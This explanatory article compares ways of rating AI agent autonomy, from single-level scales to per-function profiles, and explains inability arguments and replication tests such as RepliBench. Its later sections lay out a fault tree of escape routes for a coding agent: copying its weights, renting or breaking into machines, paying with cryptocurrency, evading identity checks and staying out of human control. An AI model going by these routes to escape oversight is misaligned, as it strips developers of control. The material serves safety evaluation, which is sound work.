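# Rating the autonomy of AI agents by single capability or by whole system

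## What is being rated when an AI agent is called autonomous

An AI agent is a computer program in which an AI model works towards a goal over many steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. Companies now sell agents that write software, browse the web and answer customers. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups test agents before and after release, partly to learn whether one could do serious harm with nobody directing it, for example by breaking into a computer network or running copies of itself on machines outside its developer's control. The property being tested is usually called autonomy, and evaluators disagree about how to rate it. Some separately test each ability that a dangerous act would require. Others have the agent attempt the whole act in a closed test environment, or judge the agent together with the permissions, monitoring and people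 around it.

Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that "agent" has no standard definition. Researchers use it for a program that calls a tool, one that pursues an objective over many steps and one that changes its behaviour over time, although each needs a different kind of test. "Autonomy" is even more ambiguous because it names several properties that can vary separately.

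### A coding agent and its surroundings

Suppose an AI developer uses one of its own models to write software in-house. The model is just the trained neural network, which only takes in text and produces text. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are stored on the company's network, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Here the main tool is a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer. The model produces a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output as text, and the model produces the next command. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides this cycle into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome, and treats it as what distinguishes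 an agent from a single prompt.

The company has also given the agent the password to a cloud account so that the agent can rent computers by the hour to test its programs. The account has a spending limit, a log records every command, and a human reviewer reads the agent's changes before they enter the product. The deployed system consists of the agent, its permissions, its access to data, the log and the reviewer. The use of "system" also varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any model joined to other components for practical use, even if the only addition is a chat window.

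The scenario that worries evaluators here starts with self-exfiltration, in which the agent copies the model's weights out of the company's control. To keep a copy running, the agent would then have to rent a machine elsewhere, install the weights, pay the bills and repair whatever breaks. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the usual name for an agent's ability to obtain resources, run copies of itself and cope with new obstacles without human help.

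### Three meanings of autonomy

Someone who calls the coding agent autonomous may mean that it can finish a task without help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, similarly describe a capacity to act without external direction or control. They cite an old philosophical distinction between freedom from constraint and the power to pursue one's goals unaided. A test of ability measures the second. What counts as help is not always clear, because someone may have helped in advance by putting a step-by-step recipe for the task in the scaffold. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) distinguishes open instructions, which test whether the agent can discover a method, from detailed scaffolds, which test whether it can carry out and adapt a method it has been given.

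"Autonomous" may also mean that the agent has permission to act without approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design decision separate from capability. On their definition a very able agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A feeble one that can call only a calculator has high autonomy if it works through sums all day with nobody supervising. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare the situation to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to ask before doing it. They therefore give each agent two ratings, one for what it can do and one for what its organisation allows, and the rating for ability sets a ceiling on the rating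 for permission without settling it. (Published scales of autonomy differ a good deal in which of the two they grade.)

An evaluator can often tell what an agent is permitted to do without running it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected the source code of applications made with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. One AutoGen setting determines whether an agent consults a human after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Inspecting the code in this way would not show whether the agent does its work well.

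It also would not show whether anybody is watching the agent, which is the third thing "autonomous" can mean. Suppose the coding agent's reviewer has approved four hundred changes in a row and now clicks "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for this behaviour among users of the company's own coding agent. The agent's permissions have not changed, but it now acts without oversight. Conversely, a user can switch off every approval prompt and still follow the agent's work closely, ready to interrupt. For this reason, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment that depends on the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the product's design. Autonomy in this sense can be measured only where people are using the agent.

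Official texts tend to put these meanings side by side. The passage of the EU's AI Act that Cihon and colleagues quote refers to both independence from human involvement and capabilities to operate without human intervention. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's 2025 code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, lists autonomy twice among possible sources of risk, once as a model capability (the ability to operate autonomously) and once under the level of human oversight. The two entries concern different facts, since a developer could change the level of oversight without changing the model.

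### Capability, propensity and affordance

A capability is what an agent can do if it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a more careful definition, taken from philosophers, in which a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". An agent that never copies its weights may therefore still be able to. Accordingly, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, ties capability to ideal conditions, in which the agent has enough resources and instructions that bring out its best performance.

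An agent's propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. The usual statistical models of test performance assume that more ability always means a better chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that this assumption fails for propensities, because too much or too little of a tendency can do damage, and proposes a model in which success is most likely inside an "ideal band". For example, a coding agent so cautious that it asks about every line wastes its reviewer's time, while one that never asks may eventually delete a database that somebody needed.

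Affordances are the opportunities to act that an environment gives an agent, such as internet access or a password. In one example from Stix and colleagues, which closely matches the coding agent, an AI system with access to cloud account creation and credential management can allocate resources to itself or extend its own privileges. Without that access, the system still has the ability but cannot use it. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from permissions. An agent may be technically able to reach and read a social media site but not authorised to publish there, or it may be authorised to publish but unable to reach the site. For the coding agent, the cloud password is an affordance, and the company's rule about which machines it may rent is a permission.

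Some papers define these terms differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) counts an agent's own components and design as affordances, and lists code execution as a capability. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "agency" for what a system can perceive and affect, which is close to what Stix and colleagues call affordance. Readers therefore have to check how each group defines its terms before comparing ratings.

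### Two questions inside the dispute

The debate over rating single capabilities or whole systems contains two questions. One is how finely to divide ability. Evaluators could test separately whether the coding agent can find the weights, rent a server and pay for it, or they could ask the agent to produce a running copy of itself and check whether it succeeds. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* favours dividing, because it lets an organisation examine systems with many capabilities closely and check simpler ones more lightly. But dividing ability requires a list of its parts, and Stix and colleagues find no consensus on what the parts are. For instance, researchers disagree on whether an agent must be able to replicate itself before the dangers associated with autonomous replication and adaptation can arise. There is also no agreement on how several capabilities add up.

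The other question is whether to rate the model alone, the agent, or the deployed system. Anyone who rates a model and draws conclusions about an agent assumes that the agent's behavior can be inferred from how its model answers questions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls this assumption "scaffold-generalization" and doubts it, because an agent differs from a bare model in its inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper concedes, however, that its case is preliminary and the matter open. Regulation has met the same difficulty. The European Commission's chapter applies to models and expressly excludes AI systems, yet developers who sign it accept that their risk assessments should cover, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available to it in use.

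The answer to one question does not fix the answer to the other. Four possible ratings of the coding agent show this.

| Rating | How ability is divided | What is included | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script test | One ability | Model alone | Ask the model for a script that rents a server, then run the script themselves |
| Replication run | Whole task | Agent | Give the agent a terminal, a test account and dummy weights on a closed network, ask for a running copy, and leave it alone |
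| Approval test | One ability | Deployed system | Instruct the agent to rent one forbidden server, and see whether the spending limit, the log or the reviewer stops it |
| Full rehearsal | Whole task | Deployed system | Set the goal of the replication run, with the company's actual permissions, monitoring and reviewer in place |

Contrasting "a single capability" with "the whole system" means comparing the script test with the full rehearsal. These tests differ both in what they include and in how they divide ability, so if their results conflict, nobody can tell which difference is responsible. The replication run and the full rehearsal differ only in what they include, so conflicting results would point to the safeguards. The approval test and the full rehearsal cover the same deployed system and differ only in how they divide ability.

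### What the ratings are for

Developers use evaluations to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. Those who follow the European Commission's chapter fully assess a model's risks before putting it on the market. If they find the risk unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess it again. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests as an early warning. They set the points for these tests in advance, for example when training has used a certain amount of computing power or when the model gains new affordances. Many companies tie safeguards to test results through a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger protection. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated policies in 2025 on managing the risks of more capable models. These policies differ in how they divide autonomy.

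A component test checks for one ability that a larger dangerous task is thought to require. The script test and the approval test are both component tests. In a whole-task test, one agent must carry out every step of the task without human help. In both kinds of test, the agent passes by completing what the evaluators set, so a pass is usually the worrying result.

Any such result depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance, such as by giving it clearer instructions, better tools or further training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that success on a test depends heavily on which examples the testers choose and how they present the task. Success also depends on the number of attempts, so evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the coding agent completes a task in one attempt out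 of five, and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for a customer who wants dependable work, but pass@5 may be more relevant to the risk of stolen weights, since one success could be enough if earlier failures have not alerted anyone.

The same agent can therefore pass one rating and fail another without either rating being wrong. If the model writes a correct rental script but the agent can't recover when the cloud provider rejects a payment, it passes the script test and fails the replication run. The reverse can happen if the provider has changed its commands since the model was trained. The model gets the script wrong, but the agent, with a terminal, reads the error message, looks up the new command and goes on to produce a running copy. Anyone relying on the script test would then be falsely reassured.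 An agent might also complete the replication run but fail the full rehearsal because the reviewer notices an odd purchase on the first morning. A developer deciding whether to release the model to thousands of customers, most of whom have no such reviewer, has good reason to look at the replication run. A manager deciding whether this one deployment can continue as it is will care more about the full rehearsal, and will need a new one if the company raises the spending limit or the reviewer leaves.

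## One level for the whole agent or a rating for each function

Each of the autonomy scales that Lassiter and Bent collected for their survey gives an agent a single level. Most of the scales stop at level 5, but they measure different things, so the same agent can rank in the middle of one scale and at the top of another. People who study automated machinery, cars and weapons ran into the same problem earlier, and several of them chose to rate each function of a machine separately.

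### What the whole-agent scales rank

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale from the levels of automation that regulators use for self-driving cars. An A.0 system can do only what its principal (the person or people directing it) dictates. At A.1 it can do one automated task, and at A.2 it can do a range of them while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others. At A.5 it does everything without oversight. The scale ranks systems mainly by how many tasks they cover, although supervision also decreases as coverage grows. An agent that could do every task but needed approval for each one has no obvious place on the scale.

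Feng and colleagues rank the user's role instead. They illustrate all five levels with one agent, whose model, tools and computer stay the same, and one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work while the agent offers search queries or completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides a shared plan with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work itself but asks the user questions, such as which sources are reliable. The user can request changes but can no longer edit the work directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs a signature. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

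A third approach ranks agents by how much control the model has over the running program. At the lowest level in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), the program only prints the model's output. At the second level, the model picks between paths that a developer has written. At the third, it chooses which function to call and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which step comes next and whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents of this last kind, because the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They reached this conclusion about likely harms by sorting statements about benefits and harms from research, product pages, case studies and news articles, and did not count actual incidents.

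The coding agent from the previous section, with its terminal and its human reviewer, shows how far the three scales can diverge.

| Scale | What it ranks | Coding agent as it stands | If the company drops the reviewer | If fixed tools replace the terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Tasks covered, with supervision falling as coverage grows | A.3 | A.4 or A.5 | A.3, or lower if the tools cover few tasks |
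| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 4, approver | Level 5, if people can only watch it and switch it off | Level 4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Control over the program | Top level | Top level | One level lower |

Removing the reviewer would change the first two ratings but not the third, while removing the terminal would lower the third and might not affect the others. A rule banning agents above "level 4" would allow the coding agent on the first two scales and forbid it on the third. The agent's top rating on the third scale assumes that writing and running new code is enough. Elsewhere in their paper, Mitchell and colleagues add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", in which case the spending limit might keep the agent out of the top level.

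The same label can mean different things on different scales. Lassiter and Bent also describe a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues that names the AI's role, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. On that scale, a "consultant" is an AI that a person calls on for help, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is a person whom the AI calls on. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses four levels, defined by whether the system only recommends an action, acts after approval, acts unless somebody stops it, or acts with no human involved. A scale from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ranks agents by how long their tasks would take a person, from minutes to months. The time horizon is based on the same idea.

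### Several ratings for one agent

Cihon and colleagues inspected the code of AutoGen applications and scored each one as lower, middle or higher on five attributes, without giving it an overall level. Two attributes concern impact: the actions the agent can take (conversation only, preset tools, or running any code) and its environment (restricted, isolated in a container on the machine, or open to both the machine and the internet). The other three concern oversight: whether exchanges between the program's agents follow a fixed course, have a limit or can go on indefinitely; how often the program consults a human; and whether users get a dashboard, a log or nothing. The raters based most of these scores on particular settings in the code. For instance, they scored the environment as higher if the developer had switched the container off.

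Three researchers scored ten applications this way. Eight received the highest score for actions, seven received the highest score for environment, and seven never consulted their users. The pattern varied across applications. Composio and GPT-Academic can both run arbitrary code with open access to the machine and the internet. Composio never consults its user but follows a fixed course, while GPT-Academic consults its user after every step but sets no end to the exchanges between its agents. Deciding which is more autonomous overall requires first deciding whether following a fixed course or consulting the user limits autonomy more.

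The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed most about the exchanges between agents (0.67) and least about actions (0.30), partly because developers add tools that don't appear in AutoGen's settings. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness, because the harm an agent could cause depends heavily on what it can do. The method's great advantage is that a rater can assess an agent before it runs.

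Feng and colleagues object that code does not show how an agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the required success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a person approves or rejects its actions, then in later rounds gives advice, then shares the work, until the agent succeeds. Its level depends on the least help it needs to pass. This procedure fits poorly with their own definition of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. If a developer swaps in a stronger model and changes nothing else, the agent needs less help and its level rises, even though nobody has redesigned how it interacts with its user.

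Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, avoid this problem by rating capability and permission separately. Capability runs from C1, a model or tool that returns results when called, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. A C3 system is a "junior operator" that completes tasks people define, and a C4 system is a "senior operator" that works out its own route to a goal. Permission runs from A1 to A5 (unrelated to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels), nicknamed for what the humans do: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on and mind off. An A2 agent may only advise. An A3 agent may act under supervision, provided a human approves the action or someone can undo or mitigate it. An A4 agent may pursue a goal within fixed limits without approval for each step.

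Reviewers start from the highest permission the capability rating allows and lower it until the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company has to redesign the application. One system they reviewed finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rated it C4 but allowed it only A3, since a repair job running unchecked could corrupt other data. Another helps engineers who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. They rated it C3 and allowed it only to advise (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

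The capability ratings are less precise than the pairs of numbers make them look. Zheng and colleagues avoided tying them to benchmarks because benchmarks go out of date. Reviewers instead judge what a system visibly does, such as breaking a goal into steps, so an agent that planned often but badly might still qualify as C4. The framework separates two meanings of autonomy, but each of its numbers still covers everything the system does.

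### Rating functions in automation, driving and weapons

Numbered levels are much older than AI agents. In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea machines, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. In an essay hosted by the STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recounts how influential the levels became and quotes Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken them "more seriously than were expected".

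Sheridan helped refine them in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a paper meant to help decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. It gives a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. The coding agent would rate high on the first two, because it reads files and error messages and works out what is wrong without help. It would rate fairly high on deciding which lines to change, but lower on carrying out the decision, because its changes reach the product only after the reviewer has read them. An engineer worried about bad changes could keep that last rating low and leave the others high, which isn't possible with a single level for the whole agent.

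Some work on this scheme moves back towards a single number. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) responds to doubts about whether the scheme helps designers by simplifying and elaborating a model based on the "degree of automation", a quantity that combines stage and level.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, is the driving standard that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted. Its levels apply to whichever feature is engaged at the time, though it is widely misread as a rating of cars. The six levels run from no driving automation (0) to full driving automation (5). At level 2 the human still does part of the driving. At level 3 the automated system does all of it while engaged, but the human must be ready to take over. The same car can operate at level 3 in a motorway queue, level 2 on the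 open road and level 0 on the driver's own street. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels apply to the engaged feature because a vehicle's features may not always be engaged or even available. Each feature also has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it is built for, such as a particular neighbourhood in good weather.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the J3016 scale to AI agents by giving each system a single level. They rate a Waymo self-driving car A.4, and a single level loses little information there because the car has one job. But a coding agent might run tests unsupervised and need approval for every purchase, and a faithful adaptation of J3016 would give those two activities different levels.

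Military advisers in the United States were also dissatisfied with levels. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) ties autonomy to particular actions. Bornstein's Pentagon briefing, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015), repeats the board's definition of autonomy as a capability, or set of capabilities, that lets a particular action of a system be automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". The board recommended a framework with three facets, one of which concerns the scope of control. FAS's summary of the report, *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, stresses that autonomy here means automating a particular function within programmed limits, not computers making independent decisions. In this sense, a drone's landing can be called autonomous, but calling the drone itself autonomous doesn't specify which of its actions is meant.

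The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon by two "critical functions": selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself does not meet this definition as long as an operator chooses each target. A gun bolted to a wall does if it picks out people and fires on them unaided, even though it can do nothing else. Mitchell and colleagues rank AI agents by overall control, but when they discuss weapons, they similarly single out the ability to engage targets without meaningful human control.

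### Combining five ratings

Anyone who rates functions separately must still eventually decide about the whole agent. Suppose evaluators want to know whether the coding agent could set up a running copy of itself outside the company. They rate it on five functions, from 0 (cannot do it) to 5 (does it reliably without help). In this invented example, the agent scores 4 for copying the weights, 5 for renting a machine, 4 for installing the model, 1 for paying the bills and 2 for repairing breakdowns. The company's policy requires stronger safeguards for any agent with an overall rating of 3 or more.

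The minimum of the five scores is 1 and the maximum is 5. The mean is (4 + 5 + 4 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 3.2. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, is 160^(1/5), or about 2.8. So the agent needs stronger safeguards according to the maximum and the mean, but not according to the minimum and the geometric mean. The table shows what happens if only the score for paying the bills changes.

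| Rule | Paying rated 0 | Paying rated 1 | Paying rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0, no | 1, no | 2, no |
| Maximum | 5, yes | 5, yes | 5, yes |
| Mean | 3.0, yes | 3.2, yes | 3.6, yes |
| Geometric mean | 0, no | 2.8, no | 3.4, yes |

Each rule assumes something about how the functions fit together. The minimum works if the agent needs all five and nothing can make up for a missing one. Self-replication is roughly like this, since the cloud provider will shut down a machine that nobody pays for. But if an accomplice paid the bills, the minimum of the other four scores would be 2, and if the accomplice also did the repairs, it would be 4. The maximum works if any one of the functions would be dangerous by itself. That isn't so here, because the 5 comes from renting a machine, which the agent does every day as part of its job. If the fear is that the agent might pass the weights to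 an outsider, the relevant score is the 4 for copying them, and there is no need to combine it with the others.

The arithmetic mean lets a high score in one function offset a low score in another. That may suit an employer who wants a generally useful assistant, but an agent skilled at renting machines still needs money to rent one. The geometric mean penalizes low scores more heavily and is zero if any score is zero.

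In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) combines scores from 0 to 1 on ten axes, among them planning, memory, tool use and self-revision (the ability to improve itself without human labelling). He chose a weighted geometric mean to penalise lopsided systems. With this kind of mean, a zero on any weighted axis makes the whole index zero. His two lowest levels, which cover scripted office software and early language-model agents, both specify a self-revision score of zero, so every system on either level has the same index, zero. Chojecki gives the physical embodiment axis no weight for software agents. Otherwise a program with no body would always score zero, however able it was.

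Chojecki assigns levels by gates, which are separate pass marks that a system must reach on each axis, rather than by the index. For example, AAI-3, his level just below full general intelligence, requires at least 0.75 for autonomy but only 0.4 for self-revision. This works like the minimum rule with a different pass mark for each function, and it usefully shows which function kept a system out of the next level.

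Levels are ranks, and the gaps between them may not be equal, which is a further problem for both kinds of mean. A second agent that scores 3 on all five functions has a mean of 3.0, so it ranks below the coding agent at 3.2. Suppose the evaluators then decide that the step from 2 to 3 matters most, because an agent stops needing help there, and they renumber levels 3, 4 and 5 as 5, 6 and 7. The coding agent's mean becomes (6 + 7 + 6 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 4.4 and the second agent's becomes 5. The order reverses, although nobody has learned anything new about either agent. The minimum puts the second agent ahead under both numberings.

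All four formulas can also underrate a whole system, because each gives a result between the lowest and highest component scores, and a system can be more capable than any of its parts. Zheng and colleagues rated each component agent in ExxonMobil's data-repair system C3, so the minimum, the maximum and both means are all 3. They rated the whole system C4 because of how the agents worked together. A supervising agent could take a request to "find and fix data gaps" and send it in turn to one component that finds the gap, another that diagnoses the cause and a third that starts the repair.

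### The case for a level and the case for a profile

The best argument for a single level is that non-specialists have to use it. At ExxonMobil the reviewers include lawyers and risk managers, and Zheng and colleagues warn that such teams will apply an overly complex framework inconsistently or ignore it. A single level is also easy to write into a rule. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that A.1 agents might need only periodic review, while A.4 agents might need continuous monitoring and a way to override them. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. Other developers could then quickly see what sort of agent they were connecting to their own. A developer who added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment would have to renew the certificate.

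However, agents with the same autonomy level can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, put both AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools for operating a computer, at A.3. AlphaGo chooses its moves alone, but people start and end its games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. They rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher on the other three properties. On efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are, AlphaGo scores 1 out of 5 and Claude 3. On the complexity of the goals it can pursue, AlphaGo scores 2 and Claude 4, and on generality AlphaGo scores 1 and Claude 3. A law that applied from A.3 upwards would impose the same duties on a program that can affect only a game board and on one that can act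 on the internet.

Rating a single capability can also mislead. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that earns money unaided and a level 4 agent that can do so only if its user clicks "approve". A safety policy that tests only whether an agent can earn money by itself would treat the second as safer, even though the two pose similar risks if a click is all that separates them.

A defender of levels can reply that autonomy was never meant to measure danger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would presumably agree, since they introduced the other three ratings to fill that gap. But then a rule about dangerous agents has to refer to those ratings too, and whoever writes it is using a profile. Any single scale that includes supervision faces another objection. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that an agent can have more autonomy only if outside direction is less frequent or weaker. Shneiderman complains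 that one-dimensional scales represent only situations like this, in which more automation must mean less human control. The coding agent is different, because a better model could let it finish far more work alone while the spending limit, the log and the reviewer all stayed in place. Zheng and colleagues can record that change by raising the capability rating and leaving the permission rating unchanged.

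Profiles have drawbacks too. Somebody has to choose the functions, and Stix and colleagues found no consensus on how to break down the abilities that worry evaluators most. Raters also have to score the functions consistently, which the three raters in the AutoGen study did not do for actions. These problems do not show that whole-agent levels are more reliable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give reasons for their ratings of four systems but no figures on whether other raters would agree, and Zheng and colleagues leave the study of how such judgments vary to future work.

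A rule can be simple without covering the whole agent, which weakens the argument from simplicity. The Red Cross definition covers only two of the things a weapon can do. A company could likewise forbid its coding agent to pay for computers outside the company's account without approval, and a lawyer could easily apply that rule. Such rules work when people know in advance which functions are dangerous. When they don't, a level for the whole agent is still useful as a coarse filter, provided its definition makes clear whether it ranks tasks, the user's role or control over the program. Ratings by function are more informative for decisions about a known danger, and people should combine them according to what the dangerous act requires. Zheng and colleagues began with a level for the whole system but have moved some way toward rating by function. They expect individual workflows of the oilfield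 system to advance from A2 to A3 one at a time, as checks on each improve, while the rest of the system continues only to give advice.

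## What component tests can and cannot rule out

When a dangerous act requires several abilities together, evaluators can sometimes rule it out without combining scores, because an agent that lacks one of the abilities cannot do the act, however well it does on the others. Evaluators call this an inability argument, and it is the main reason for testing components. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that AI developers were relying mainly on such arguments to show that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. The argument works only if the tests cover the right abilities and a failed test means that the agent really lacks the ability.

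### The argument, premise by premise

A developer usually presents an inability argument as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. An inability argument about self-replication by the coding agent might run as follows.

1. To set up a lasting copy of itself without human help, the agent must be able to obtain its weights (A), obtain a machine (B), install itself on that machine (C) and keep the copy running (D).
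2. If the agent had one of these abilities, it would pass the test of that ability.
3. The agent failed at least one of the four tests.
4. So it lacks at least one of the four abilities.
5. So it cannot set up a lasting copy of itself without human help.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it must doubt a premise. But if the agent passed all four tests, the premises would not show that A, B, C and D are enough, or that the agent could do the same things outside the tests.

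*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a more demanding version. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists the strategies by which users or AI systems could cause an unacceptable outcome if there were no restrictions. It then designs "proxy tasks" that a system must be able to do to carry out those strategies. The developer trains the system specifically on the proxy tasks, and the system must still fail them. The argument also requires that this training reliably brings out the system's abilities, that the system does not acquire the missing ability while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and AI systems it stands in for.

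In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an inability argument for cyberattacks in a format that exposes each assumption. Whenever they break a claim into parts, they add a "side-claim" that the parts cover everything. They also add a side-claim that a test represents the real situation whenever they use a claim about that test in place of one about real ability. They then list "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the system does badly.

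### AND branches and OR branches

Whether an ability is necessary depends on how many routes lead to the dangerous act. Safety engineers map these routes with fault trees. The analyst starts from one undesired event, such as the failure of a main engine, and reasons backwards to its causes, as NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains. Gates join the causes to their effects. As IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* defines them, the event above an OR gate occurs if any event below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it do. When evaluators apply the method to an AI agent, the undesired event is the agent's success at the dangerous act.

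A small tree for the coding agent could look like this.

- **A lasting copy outside the company** (AND: the agent needs all four)
  - Obtain the weights by copying them from the company's servers
  - Obtain a machine (OR: either will do)
    - Rent one (AND: the agent needs both)
      - Open an account with a cloud provider
      - Pay (OR: either will do), with cryptocurrency or through a bank account, for which it must pass an identity check
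    - Break into a machine that belongs to someone else
  - Install the model and its scaffold
  - Keep the copy running and out of human control

This tree contains three complete routes: renting with cryptocurrency, renting through a bank and breaking in. An agent that cannot pass the bank's identity check still has the other two. Failing one branch of an OR gate therefore does not by itself rule out success.

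NASA also describes how to convert a fault tree into a "success tree", which gives conditions that guarantee the undesired event will not occur. The analyst swaps the AND and OR gates and replaces each event with its absence. For the coding agent, this produces five conditions, any one of which is enough to rule out replication. The agent cannot replicate if it is unable to copy the weights, unable to install itself or unable to keep the copy running. It also cannot replicate if it can neither break into a machine nor open a cloud account, or if it can neither break in nor pay by either method.

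Component tests are therefore most informative about abilities that every route requires. Which abilities those are depends on the circumstances. For example, if the company published its model's weights, the agent could download them, and its inability to steal them would no longer matter.

### From the 2023 tests to RepliBench

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes an early set of component tests by ARC Evals, now called METR. The group built four agents and gave them 12 tasks it considered easier than replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, even though the evaluators overrode the models' refusals and simulated some of the steps. This was good evidence that those four agents could not replicate, since an agent that fails at something easier will probably fail at replication too. It was poor evidence about later agents, and ARC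 Evals did not present it as a limit on what they might do.

A researcher at the group, writing in a personal capacity, then asked how capable an agent would have to be to justify concern. Under the proposed threshold, the agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with its own weights, its scaffold's code, internet access and some money. It must pay for and create copies of itself, cope with ordinary changes such as a website closing, and have a plausible chance of surviving attempts to shut it down.

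The proposal came with two main lists of tasks. One had basic tasks, such as opening an email account and a cloud account, or repairing a small bug in the agent's own browsing tool. Almost any agent above the threshold could do these, so failing one suggests that an agent is below it. The other list had harder tasks, such as phishing for a student's password and building a booking website for a paying client. An agent might replicate without some of these harder skills, so failing one or two proves little, but an agent that passed even a few would deserve a closer look.

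In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *RepliBench*, a much larger set of component tests. *RepliBench* uses a modified fault tree to divide replication into four domains, then divides those further until each branch ends in something evaluators can test. It has 20 task families and 86 individual tasks, although the opening of AISI's blog post gives 65.

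| Domain | Example task | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Succeeded against simple defences but struggled with more realistic ones |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, or fool an identity check with a fabricated ID and matching selfie | Rented machines and handled cryptocurrency well but failed the identity check completely |
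| Replicating onto computers | Deploy copies across a network, then see whether a copy can do the same | Struggled to set up robust copies from scratch |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines remotely | Struggled to maintain access |

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues report in *RepliBench* that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest variants counted.

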